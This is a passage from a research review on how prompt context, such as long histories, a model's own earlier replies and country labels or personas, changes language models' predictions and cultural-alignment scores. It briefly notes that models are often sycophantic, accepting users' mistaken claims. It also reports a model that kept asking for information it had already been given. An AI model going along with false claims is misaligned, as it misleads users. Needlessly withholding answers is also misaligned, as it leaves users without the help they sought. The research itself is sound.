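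The researchers also tried having the model first copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the benefit was unrelated to length, since the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays. The method depends on identifying the relevant text, which is easy for a maths problem but much harder for a purchase that may follow from any of a thousand earlier clicks.

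### Long chat histories

Hong and colleagues at Chroma call the decline in performance as prompts grow "context rot". Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

The most relevant of these tests used 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. The prompt contained either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short prompt. Step-by-step reasoning improved results with both prompts but didn't eliminate the difference. The comparison shows that removing irrelevant chat helps, but it can't show why, because shortening the prompt also removed the distractions and the need to search.

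Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often replied that the history didn't contain the answer, which accounts for much of their drop in performance. In a related test with misleading sentences, GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers. In a forecast scored by cross-entropy, such confident mistakes would raise the loss far more than declining to answer would.

Other tests kept the question and the answer sentence fixed and added only unrelated text. Accuracy still fell with length, and fell faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding one sentence that was related to the question but didn't answer it lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Hong and colleagues don't have an explanation for this.

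In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) put unrelated chats before 198 difficult science questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% with no earlier chat to 45.3% with 4,000 tokens of chat, and was 45.8% with 64,000. The smaller Claude Haiku barely changed, from 36.5% to 35.2%. For GPT-4o, having any earlier conversation seems to have mattered more than its length. If dilution were the main cause, its accuracy should have kept falling as the chat grew.

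They found much larger drops when the earlier conversation was a quiz on other subjects and the instructions appeared only at the beginning. With 64,000 tokens of quiz, Gemini Flash's score fell from 47.6% to 12.8%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably giving many answers in the wrong format. Repeating the instructions just before the final question raised the score to 43.8%. If an experiment on interaction histories gives the instructions only at the beginning, the same problem could look like a failure to learn from the history.

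### Copying from the prompt

Language models also tend to give higher probability to words already in the prompt, even when they are irrelevant to the question. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. For example, a model is more likely to answer "France" when asked which country Tokyo is in if the prompt includes the sentence "Paris is part of France".

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured the effect for whole sentences in 26 open models. A true statement about something else reduced the Llama 3.1 8B base model's accuracy on factual questions from 79.4% to 44.7%, and a false statement about the subject of the question reduced it to 22.4%. The post-trained version's accuracy fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% with the true statement and to 55.3% with the false one.

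They also used 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values. Before each question, they inserted a statement of opinion about a different survey question and checked whether the model's answer stayed on the same side as without the statement. The table gives averages for six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Answers that stayed on the same side (%) | After a supporting statement | After an opposing statement |
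|---|---|---|
| Model had answered in support | 82.1 | 73.4 |
| Model had answered in opposition | 54.9 | 63.6 |

In both rows, answers were 8.7 points more stable when the statement took the same side as the model's original answer. Even then, 18% of supporting answers and 36% of opposing ones changed. Most of the instability therefore came from having any statement in the prompt rather than from the side it took. Some of it may also be measurement error, because Liu and Chu assigned answers to a side by how similar their wording was to two model-written statements.

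On the factual questions, Liu and Chu traced the copying to particular attention heads. Switching off a shared set of 2% to 4% of the heads cut the average rise in log-probability per token from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off the same number at random left it at 2.01, which shows that the shared heads help cause the copying. Switching off the shared set also raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% when the prompt contained a distracting statement, but lowered it by about 2 points when there was no statement. Liu and Chu didn't run this test on the survey questions.

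Larger models copied less but were influenced more by the general topic. In the Qwen3 family, the boost to a repeated opinion statement fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest, while the boost to a supporting answer on a different question rose from 0.06 to 0.27.

Copying can improve a forecast when people repeat themselves. If someone has chosen A in eight of ten rounds, the forecast should favour A. But if each repetition made the model more likely to copy, it could give A a probability well above 80%, and that kind of overconfidence raises cross-entropy. Liu and Chu put only one statement in each prompt, so they didn't test whether repetition has this effect.

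### How much distant text changed predictions in earlier models

Before researchers tested long prompts with questions, they used perplexity to measure how much models relied on distant text. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Context beyond the last 200 tokens or so improved its perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with unrelated text did. The model seemed to keep a rough idea of the topic but lose the order of events.

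*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a transformer that could read about 8,000 tokens. The model predicted the same tokens from books with different amounts of preceding text, and its perplexity stopped improving once it had about 2,000 tokens of that text. More text than that helped mainly with words the model could copy from far back, such as names.

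On infrequent tokens, perplexity fell from about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context to 1,180 with 5,000, then rose back to 1,200 with longer contexts. This is a rare measurement of cross-entropy rising with context on fixed targets, but the rise is less than 0.02 nats. The plateau probably reflected this model's limits, because the newer models that Lufkin and colleagues tested on books improved with every doubling of context.

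Distant text could help even older models if something other than the model selected it. *Go Forth and Prosper* (Koncel-Kedziorski and Smith, 2021) used GPT-2 models with a window of 1,024 tokens, filling half with the most recent text and half with eight short passages from anywhere earlier in the document. For the small GPT-2 model, this lowered perplexity on scientific papers to 18.4, from 21.0 when recent text filled the whole window. The prompt was no longer than before, so the gain came from its contents.

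They trained the selector to estimate how much each passage would improve the model's predictions. For comparison, they picked the passages that shared the most words with the text to be predicted, which requires knowing that text in advance. With the large GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, word overlap lowered perplexity only from 16.56 to 16.43, while the trained selector lowered it to 15.64. Chen and colleagues chose app interactions by similarity and saw no average gain. A selector trained on what improves predictions might do better with personal records too.

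## When the history includes the model's own replies

In a chat, the model wrote much of the interaction history. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, along with the user's messages. If the model makes a wrong guess early on, that guess stays in the prompt, and the model may later treat it as evidence.

Most of the experiments on human choices described so far avoid this problem because the prompt contains the person's real choices rather than the model's predictions. But when a model holds a conversation or simulates a person for many rounds, its own output becomes part of its input.

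In the earlier example, half the people choose A 80% of the time and half choose it 20% of the time. If a model with no history must name a choice, writes "A", and then treats that answer as the person's own choice, its forecast for A rises from 0.5 to 0.68. After three such guesses the forecast is 0.79, although the model has learned nothing about the person. The expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.10 bits after one guess and 1.30 after three. Each guess also makes the model more likely to write "A" again, which increases the error further.

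An ideal predictor would not make this mistake. The model produced its reply from the earlier messages and some random sampling, so the reply adds nothing about the user that those messages don't already contain. The exception is when the user responds to the reply, because a message like "No, the other one" means little without it.

### Tasks revealed piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model a whole task at once with revealing it over several messages, the "sharded" version. One of its maths problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The sharded version starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the other facts one message at a time, with the melting last. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target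 will say three hours. When it then learns about the melting, the correct answer becomes five hours, but its prompt still contains the earlier answer.

The study covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Scores were on average 39% lower in the sharded conversations than with the original single prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 93.8% to 67.9%. These scores measure task success, so they aren't direct evidence about cross-entropy.

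Rewording the tasks explains little of this drop. When Laban and colleagues listed all the pieces in one prompt, models kept 95.1% of their original performance. The scoring also favoured the conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of the paper).

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per condition and measured how much the scores varied. Moving from a single prompt to a conversation lowered the 90th percentile of a model's scores by about 16%, but it more than doubled the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, to around 50 points. Feedback would produce this pattern, because a good early guess would lead to success and a bad one to failure. The pattern doesn't prove that feedback is the cause, since any longer exchange gives small random differences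 more chances to grow. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still showed a gap of around 30 points when sampling randomness was set to its minimum for both the model and the simulated user.

The number of messages doesn't seem to be the main problem. Both of these models became much less reliable even when a task came in only two pieces, but they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time about as well as one they received all at once. A translator can add each new sentence to the existing translation, whereas a new fact about the snowballs changes the whole answer.

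### Results from newer models

The technology news site The Decoder reports in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. According to the article, the 33% is relative to the single-prompt list. The original drop was roughly 36% by that comparison, rather than 39%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

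Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores in sharded conversations fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers scored only the final reply, so these losses aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

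The effect can be much smaller on other tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split up 750 questions that require combining several facts, such as a question about a film made by the person who voiced a certain character. Ten models answered from memory, and Handa and Azad scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. Splitting the questions lowered the average score from 23.0 to 19.0. Rewording the question as a list of clues accounted for 2.5 points of the drop, and spreading the clues over a conversation for only 1.5. When the models could also search a collection of documents, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points on average and Gemma 4 31B only 0.7.

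Some results that look like the same effect are harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups were different requests from the opening ones, and the automated judge wasn't given the tool results from earlier in the conversation, so it could not always identify the source of the model's information. *ToolTurns* says that the drop does not isolate the effect of depending on earlier dialogue.

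### Removing or replacing the replies

A sharded conversation differs from a single prompt in several ways besides including the model's own replies. Laban and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the replies when they tried to repair the conversations. In one version, the user restated every piece of the task in a final message. In another, each message repeated all the earlier pieces. The table gives average scores on four of the six kinds of task.

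| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Single prompt, list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Sharded, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The last message restated everything, so it contained the same information as the single-prompt list. Even so, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Missing information can't explain this, so something in the earlier conversation must have caused the drop. It could be the model's replies, the user's earlier messages or the added length.

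*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) kept the user's messages and removed only the model's replies. It tested three models on 48 of the sharded maths problems, each with four to nine messages.

| Problems solved by the end | User's messages only | With the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95.8% | 85.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 6.3% |

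The drops for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B were statistically significant, but the one for Llama 4 Scout was not. Across the three models, 34 cases succeeded only when the replies were removed, and 5 succeeded only when they were kept. The user's side of the conversation was identical in both versions, so keeping the replies caused the loss. But removing them also shortened the prompt, so this experiment can't show whether their content or their length was responsible.

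Li and colleagues separated the effect of the replies' length from the effect of their content. They took finished sharded conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final reply to the same user messages. In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The short replacements raised scores by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8. Shortening the history therefore added almost nothing, and the benefit came from removing what the replies said. Repeated filler is an odd input, as the length tests in the previous section showed, but it seems to have done no harm here.

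Across all 2,973 conversations, the short replacements raised the average score by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7. The five models had lost an average of 18.6 points in the sharded conversations, so the replacements recovered about a seventh of the loss. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 13.3 points on writing code. Four models improved on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points.

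A draft function in an earlier reply is probably useful when the user adds a requirement, which would explain the loss on code. The replies may therefore have caused more than a seventh of the damage, because their benefits would have offset some of it.

On tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacements turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed on a rerun even without the replacements. Li and colleagues had set random sampling to its minimum, but when they repeated 60 of their most influential single-reply edits, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

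Those edits came from a further experiment on 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with a single prompt. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. At least one edit improved the final score in 64% of the conversations, though this figure is partly a result of trying about six edits on each. Of the individual edits, 32% helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% made things worse. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to whether replacing it helped, so a rule that deletes only the oldest or newest replies would miss many of the harmful ones.

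Training may reduce the problem without deleting any of the history. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a self-training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the accuracy models lost when maths problems were split across several messages. However, the smallest model got worse at problems given in a single prompt.

### Errors, refusals and confidence that carry over

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between people and chatbots to study what models carry over from their earlier replies. GPT-5.2 wrote new replies in 150 of these conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them for harmful carry-over. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), spread over 39% of the conversations.

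Most often, in 39 cases, the model stuck to the content or approach of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. Another 30 cases involved faulty or unsuitable code. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new code. In 27 cases, the model repeated a false statement from an earlier reply.

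Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length from Wikipedia or random computer code. None of the 96 cases in these three groups remained. Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the replies matters more than the length of the prompt. That fits the results of Li and colleagues, but this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't repeat a false statement about a novel if the statement is no longer in the prompt. These particular errors were almost bound to disappear, and the new replies could still have contained errors of other kinds.

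A model can also carry over a refusal to answer, so even correct replies can cause later mistakes. In Şenol's maths experiment, every reply had to end with either an answer or a statement that the model needed more information. Asking for more was reasonable in the early messages. But with its earlier replies in the prompt, Mistral 7B often kept asking after the user had supplied the last fact. Without those replies, it answered. The unnecessary requests account for much of its very low score.

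Şenol's second experiment suggests that models can remain consistent while their answers become less accurate. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B had to track things like budgets and warehouse stock over 100 messages that each reported changes and asked a question. With the full conversation in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five messages to about 10% after the twentieth. It fell almost as far in conversations where the questions never became harder.

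For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also drew several answers from the same prompt and compared them. Between the first five messages and the last twenty, accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, but agreement between the answers fell only from 79% to 64%, and the wording of the replies became more alike. Agreement between repeated answers is often used to estimate a model's confidence, though cross-entropy scores the model's probabilities instead. If those probabilities followed the same pattern, the model would be badly overconfident.

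The model's replies may be only part of the cause. When Şenol replaced the conversation with a correct, up-to-date summary of the budget or stock, accuracy after the twentieth message was between 65% and 71%. But the summary also made the prompt much shorter and spared the model most of the bookkeeping. The experiment didn't test a history containing only the user's messages, so it can't show how much the replies lowered accuracy.

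Agreement with the user could build up in a similar way. Models are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to go along with what the user believes. If a model accepts a mistaken claim, the prompt for its next reply contains the claim twice, once from the user and once from the model. Deleting the model's replies would remove only the model's copy. The sharded tasks can't measure this effect, because the simulated user passes on only correct parts of the task.

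### When earlier replies are worth keeping

Users often want a model to build on what it said before. In one of the real conversations, the user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." The model can't act on that without seeing its own list. It also needs to see its earlier reply when a user asks it to shorten an essay or fix code it has just written.

Huang and colleagues sorted the later messages in their real conversations by how much they depended on earlier ones. About 36% were new requests that made sense on their own. Another 31% were follow-ups with specific feedback, such as asking for a program in Python instead of Java. A model can often handle these by starting again from the user's messages. The other 33% were follow-ups without specific feedback, such as "Reflect on your response".

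They then tested four models on 350 conversations with five to ten exchanges each. GPT-5 compared the quality of replies written with the full history to that of replies written with only the user's messages, and it agreed with a human judge in 74 of 80 cases.

- Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 gave worse replies overall without the earlier replies. On new requests the two versions did about equally well. On follow-ups, the version without earlier replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.
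- For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the result depended on who had written the earlier replies. Keeping them was better when they came from the original chatbots, which were mostly GPT-4 and other leading models of their time. When the two models saw their own replies instead, they did slightly better with only the user's messages.

The original chatbots' replies may have been better and so more useful to build on. The differences for these two models were small, though. When GPT-5 judged only the final answers, without the reasoning, the DeepSeek model did slightly better with the full history. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the two models that needed their earlier replies were the smallest and the strongest of the four.

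Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better than deleting it. For three of the four models, the new replies were at least as good as with the full history, and they were typically about 25% shorter. A summary shows the model that it has already answered a question without giving it several paragraphs to repeat. Summaries had also helped with the long activity records from Kuaishou. Keeping only the most recent exchange did about as well as the summaries, probably because 40% of messages referred to nothing before that exchange.

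Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide, for each new message, whether to keep the earlier replies. It estimates the probability P that the judge would prefer the reply written with the full history, using the type of request, the length of the conversation and numerical representations of the text. It then subtracts a penalty for length:

S = P − λ(l/l̄)

Here l is the number of tokens in the earlier replies, l̄ is the average of that number over all messages, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The system keeps the replies if S reaches a chosen threshold. With GPT-5.2, it retained more than 99% of the performance of always including the full history while using 87% of the tokens.

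The classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.61, and none of its features was a statistically significant predictor by itself. It may do well mainly because keeping or dropping the replies makes little difference for many messages. At a setting chosen to save more tokens, it cut GPT-5.2's token use by 38%, and 92% of the replies were at least as good as with the full history. The same classifier gave similar results with the other three models without retraining. It can therefore reduce token use, but there is little evidence that it improves the replies.

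## Matching a culture's survey answers from country labels and examples

The prompts described so far record what people or models did earlier. A prompt can instead describe the group a person belongs to, by naming a country, listing the person's age and education, or quoting typical survey answers. Researchers use such prompts to test cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers or conduct match a culture's values and conventions. This context usually brings a model's answers closer to real people's on average, but moves them further away for some countries.

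### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

Many of these tests compare models with respondents to the World Values Survey. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the survey's latest wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2022. The organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

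Other tests use a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which turns the average answers to 24 questions into scores on six dimensions of national culture. The score for individualism, for example, is

IDV = 35(m₀₄ − m₀₁) + 35(m₀₉ − m₀₆) + C

Each m is a population's average answer to one question, on a scale from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). The questions are about job security (04), time for personal life (01), having a job that family and friends respect (09) and interesting work (06). A population scores high if it values personal time above job security and interesting work above the respect of family and friends. C is a constant added to every population's score.

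Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave this questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered 50 times as "an average person" and 50 times as an average person from each of six countries. Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as someone from a named country or group. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences on the six dimensions. The table shows this calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the United States.

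| Dimension | US survey score | Model, no country named | Difference | Model, told it is American | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (acceptance of unequal power) | 40.00 | 40.10 | 0.10 | 25.60 | 14.40 |
| Individualism | 91.00 | 103.55 | 12.55 | 104.25 | 13.25 |
| Masculinity (competition over care) | 62.00 | 43.35 | 18.65 | 26.55 | 35.45 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46.00 | 43.65 | 2.35 | 28.15 | 17.85 |
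| Long-term orientation | 25.69 | 39.00 | 13.31 | 19.00 | 6.69 |
| Indulgence | 68.08 | 73.25 | 5.17 | 78.75 | 10.67 |
| **Total distance** | | | **52.13** | | **98.31** |

Naming the right country nearly doubled the distance. An ideal predictor would not do worse on average when given the country's name, so the increase reflects a flaw in the model. The label adds only four words to the prompt, so length can't be the cause.

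### Country names

DeepSeek-V3.1 got closer to the other countries, except France. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance across all six countries for seven of the eight models. The next table adds up the distances across models instead.

| Country | No country named | Country named | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,310.12 | 1,488.70 | +178.58 | +13.6% |
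| Iran | 1,128.68 | 1,168.59 | +39.91 | +3.5% |
| United States | 1,027.74 | 892.13 | −135.61 | −13.2% |
| China | 1,676.56 | 1,387.84 | −288.72 | −17.2% |
| Japan | 1,675.41 | 1,355.34 | −320.07 | −19.1% |
| India | 1,275.93 | 991.45 | −284.48 | −22.3% |

The average gap per dimension fell from 28.1 points to 25.3, so most of the misalignment remained. Luther and Brown calculate each model's percentage change by dividing by the distance after prompting instead of before, which overstates the improvements and understates the one decline. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037.01 to 792.42, a drop of 23.6% rather than 30.87%. Llama 3.1's total rose by 37.6% rather than 27.33%.

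Five of the eight models moved away from France when told to answer as a French person. The models' total distance from France rose by 179 points, and Llama 3.1 accounts for 108 of them. Its indulgence score rose from 38 to 113, while France's is about 48, and its long-term orientation score fell from 57 to 17, while France's is about 63. One-point changes in the average answers to three of the 24 questions would produce both shifts, because the formulas multiply each answer by 25 to 40. A few changed answers can therefore determine whether cultural prompting seems to work for a country.

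The distances also depend on which models are in the study. Luther and Brown set the constant C so that the highest and lowest model scores on each dimension are equally far from 50. Without Llama 3.1's French score of 113, every other indulgence score would be about 10 points higher, which would change the distance between every model and every country.

When asked to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American survey answers than to French ones. Luther and Brown see this as a sign of American dominance in how models represent the West. But six of the eight were already closer to the American answers before the prompt mentioned France, so the label changed which country was closer for only two models.

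Cultural prompting looks more effective on another measure. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses answers to ten survey questions to place countries on two axes, survival to self-expression and traditional to secular values. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) placed five open-weight models on the map and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each country. With no country named, all five clustered near the self-expression end. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name cut the average distance by 29% to 56%. Many countries on the map lie far from the models' default position, so there was more room for improvement than with Luther and Brown's six countries.

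Eren and colleagues then had software repeatedly rewrite the instruction and keep the version that brought the model closest to a set of training countries. They tested the result on countries the software had not used. Their best method reduced Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 with the plain label to 0.82 and helped three other models, but Llama 3.3's distance rose from 0.97 to 1.35. The gains also varied by country. With one optimised prompt, GPT-OSS-120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. They also report that some prompts improved the average but worsened the match for particular countries or regions.

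### Asking for a role or a forecast

A prompt can state the user's country, ask the model to answer as if it came from that country, or ask it to predict how someone from there would answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared these prompts on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and 13 countries. They measured how far each model's answers were from the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted this distance from the model's distance when prompted in English with no country. A positive number in the table means that the prompt brought the model closer to the people it was supposed to match.

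| Average gain | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models. The true benefit may be larger, because every prompt, including the forecast prompt, told the model to pick the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure.

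Even with the forecast prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 on average but got only 0.073 closer to the human answers, leaving a distance of 0.270. Some of that distance is unavoidable because the models gave one answer to each question, while the human data are distributions. If half of a country says yes and half says no, either answer is at a distance of 0.5.

The models did best on religion, where countries differ widely and visibly, and worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. They also improved more for Jordan, Egypt and India than for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. When asked for a forecast, Qwen3-235B moved away from the actual answers of all three of the latter countries. About 40% of its answers got worse and only a quarter improved. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the large contrasts between cultures but not the finer ones.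 Where the default answer is already nearly right, a model needs to make small, selective changes, and a large change does more harm than good.

### Personas and prompt language

A persona is a description of a person for the model to imitate. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues built personas from real survey respondents by listing their region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They matched 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans who shared all of these characteristics except region, and asked four models 30 questions about values, in both English and Arabic. They left out cases where the matched pair had given the same answer, so that a model could score well only by distinguishing the two countries.

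GPT-3.5 gave the real respondent's answer in 23.4% of the Egyptian cases when the prompt was in English and 28.6% when it was in Arabic. For the Americans, the figures were 40.2% in English and 38.4% in Arabic. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, matched fewer Egyptians in Arabic than in English. Every prompt contained a persona, so these results measure the effect of the prompt's language but not of the personas.

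All four models are now very old, and the newer results in Wedgwood and colleagues' table suggest that language alone is a weak cue. Three of their four models matched a language's speakers slightly less well when prompted in that language. Better language skills don't reliably help either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched speakers' values better as their language ability increased, but OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o did so only in English.

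Age and education reveal little about someone's values, so another approach is to describe the values directly. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) took a real respondent's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence about that person's values. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then answered other questions as that person. Averaging these simulated answers over many respondents from a country gave a forecast of the country's mean answer.

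For most combinations of model and country, forecasts based on value descriptions had lower error than those based on a country name or a demographic persona. The largest improvements were for countries such as Ghana, which the other methods predicted badly. The value descriptions had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike a country name, they contain real survey data from the target country.

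In a fairer comparison, Abels and colleagues gave the models the respondent's raw answers as examples. The error was considerably higher than with descriptions written from those answers, although the underlying data were the same. This resembles the results for Kuaishou users and Polymarket accounts, where models sometimes predicted better from a summary than from the record. The language model that wrote the descriptions may also have added knowledge of its own, which would help the smaller models most.

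Even with value descriptions, the models' answers varied much less than people's. An error in the mean doesn't capture this. If half of a country picks 1 on a scale from 1 to 3 and half picks 3, a model that is certain of 2 gets the mean exactly right and every person wrong. Abels and colleagues corrected the models' probabilities with

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) exp(βr_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, and r_k is that option's number on the scale. Setting T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and β keeps the mean answer unchanged. For each question tested, they chose T using all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones, so a large part of the mismatch was overconfidence.

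### Example answers

Of these methods, giving the model example answers is the most similar to giving it an interaction history. In *Self-Alignment* (2025), Choenni and Shutova put five completed statements before each question, such as "I have no confidence in the press", each using the majority answer from the target country. The model then chose between two completions of a new statement. For each of 237 statements, they drew ten answers without examples and ten with them, and counted how many matched the country's majority answer.

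The test covered only statements where a model had given at least one wrong answer without the examples. In English, with American majority answers, the examples improved Llama 3 8B's answers on 73% of these statements, left them unchanged on 9% and worsened them on 18%. Answers improved on 70% of statements for Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 65% for Command R and 51% for BLOOMz. The method also worked in other languages with their countries' answers, but usually somewhat less well.

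The selection of statements makes these results look better than they are. The results exclude about half of the statements, which Llama 3 already got right ten times out of ten and where examples could only do harm. Some of the selected statements would also have improved by chance if Llama 3 had simply been sampled again. Still, chance wouldn't explain why examples worded like the test statement worked better than random ones.

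Scoring against the majority answer also rewards overconfidence. If 60% of a country agrees with a statement, a model that agrees ten times out of ten counts as perfectly aligned, while one that agrees six times out of ten counts as misaligned. But the second model's frequencies would better forecast a randomly chosen person's answer, with a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits. The first model's cross-entropy would be infinite because it gives no probability to disagreement.

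Llama 3's explanations of its answers often referred to the content of the examples. One explanation, for instance, was that someone with positive views on immigration would disagree that immigration increases terrorism. In rare cases, the explanation for agreeing was that the earlier statements expressed agreement. This resembles contextual entrainment, in which a model copies from its prompt.

Examples were less reliable in a study of small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) compared raw example answers with cultural norms, general statements such as "Americans hold and express core religious beliefs". The models wrote the norms, either from a topic alone or from the results of five survey questions on it. The table gives scores out of 100 for closeness to the majority answers, averaged over 18 countries.

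| Context in the prompt | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country name only | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Example answers | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
| Norms from the topic alone | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
| Norms from the most common answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Norms from all answers, ranked | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |

Example answers lowered the score for the two smaller models and raised it for the largest. Norms based on the most common answers raised it for all three, though by less than 3 points. As with the value descriptions, a general statement helped more than the data it was based on.

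### More norms, answers or people

Most of these studies vary the kind of context but not the amount, so they provide little evidence about whether a longer record helps. They do show that even very short context can make predictions worse. A country name or five example statements can't overwhelm a model's attention, so the losses they cause must come from how the model interprets them.

Wang, Zhu and Sang varied the number of norms in the prompt. With norms based on the most common answers, all three models improved steadily as the number increased. With norms based on ranked answers, the two Qwen models did best with three norms, while the Llama model did best with either the fewest or the most. Wang, Zhu and Sang suggest that the ranking added noise. Ranking the less common answers was also unlikely to help on this test, because the score depends only on the majority answer. With the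 standard number of ranked norms, every model scored within half a point of its result without norms, so the uneven pattern may mean little.

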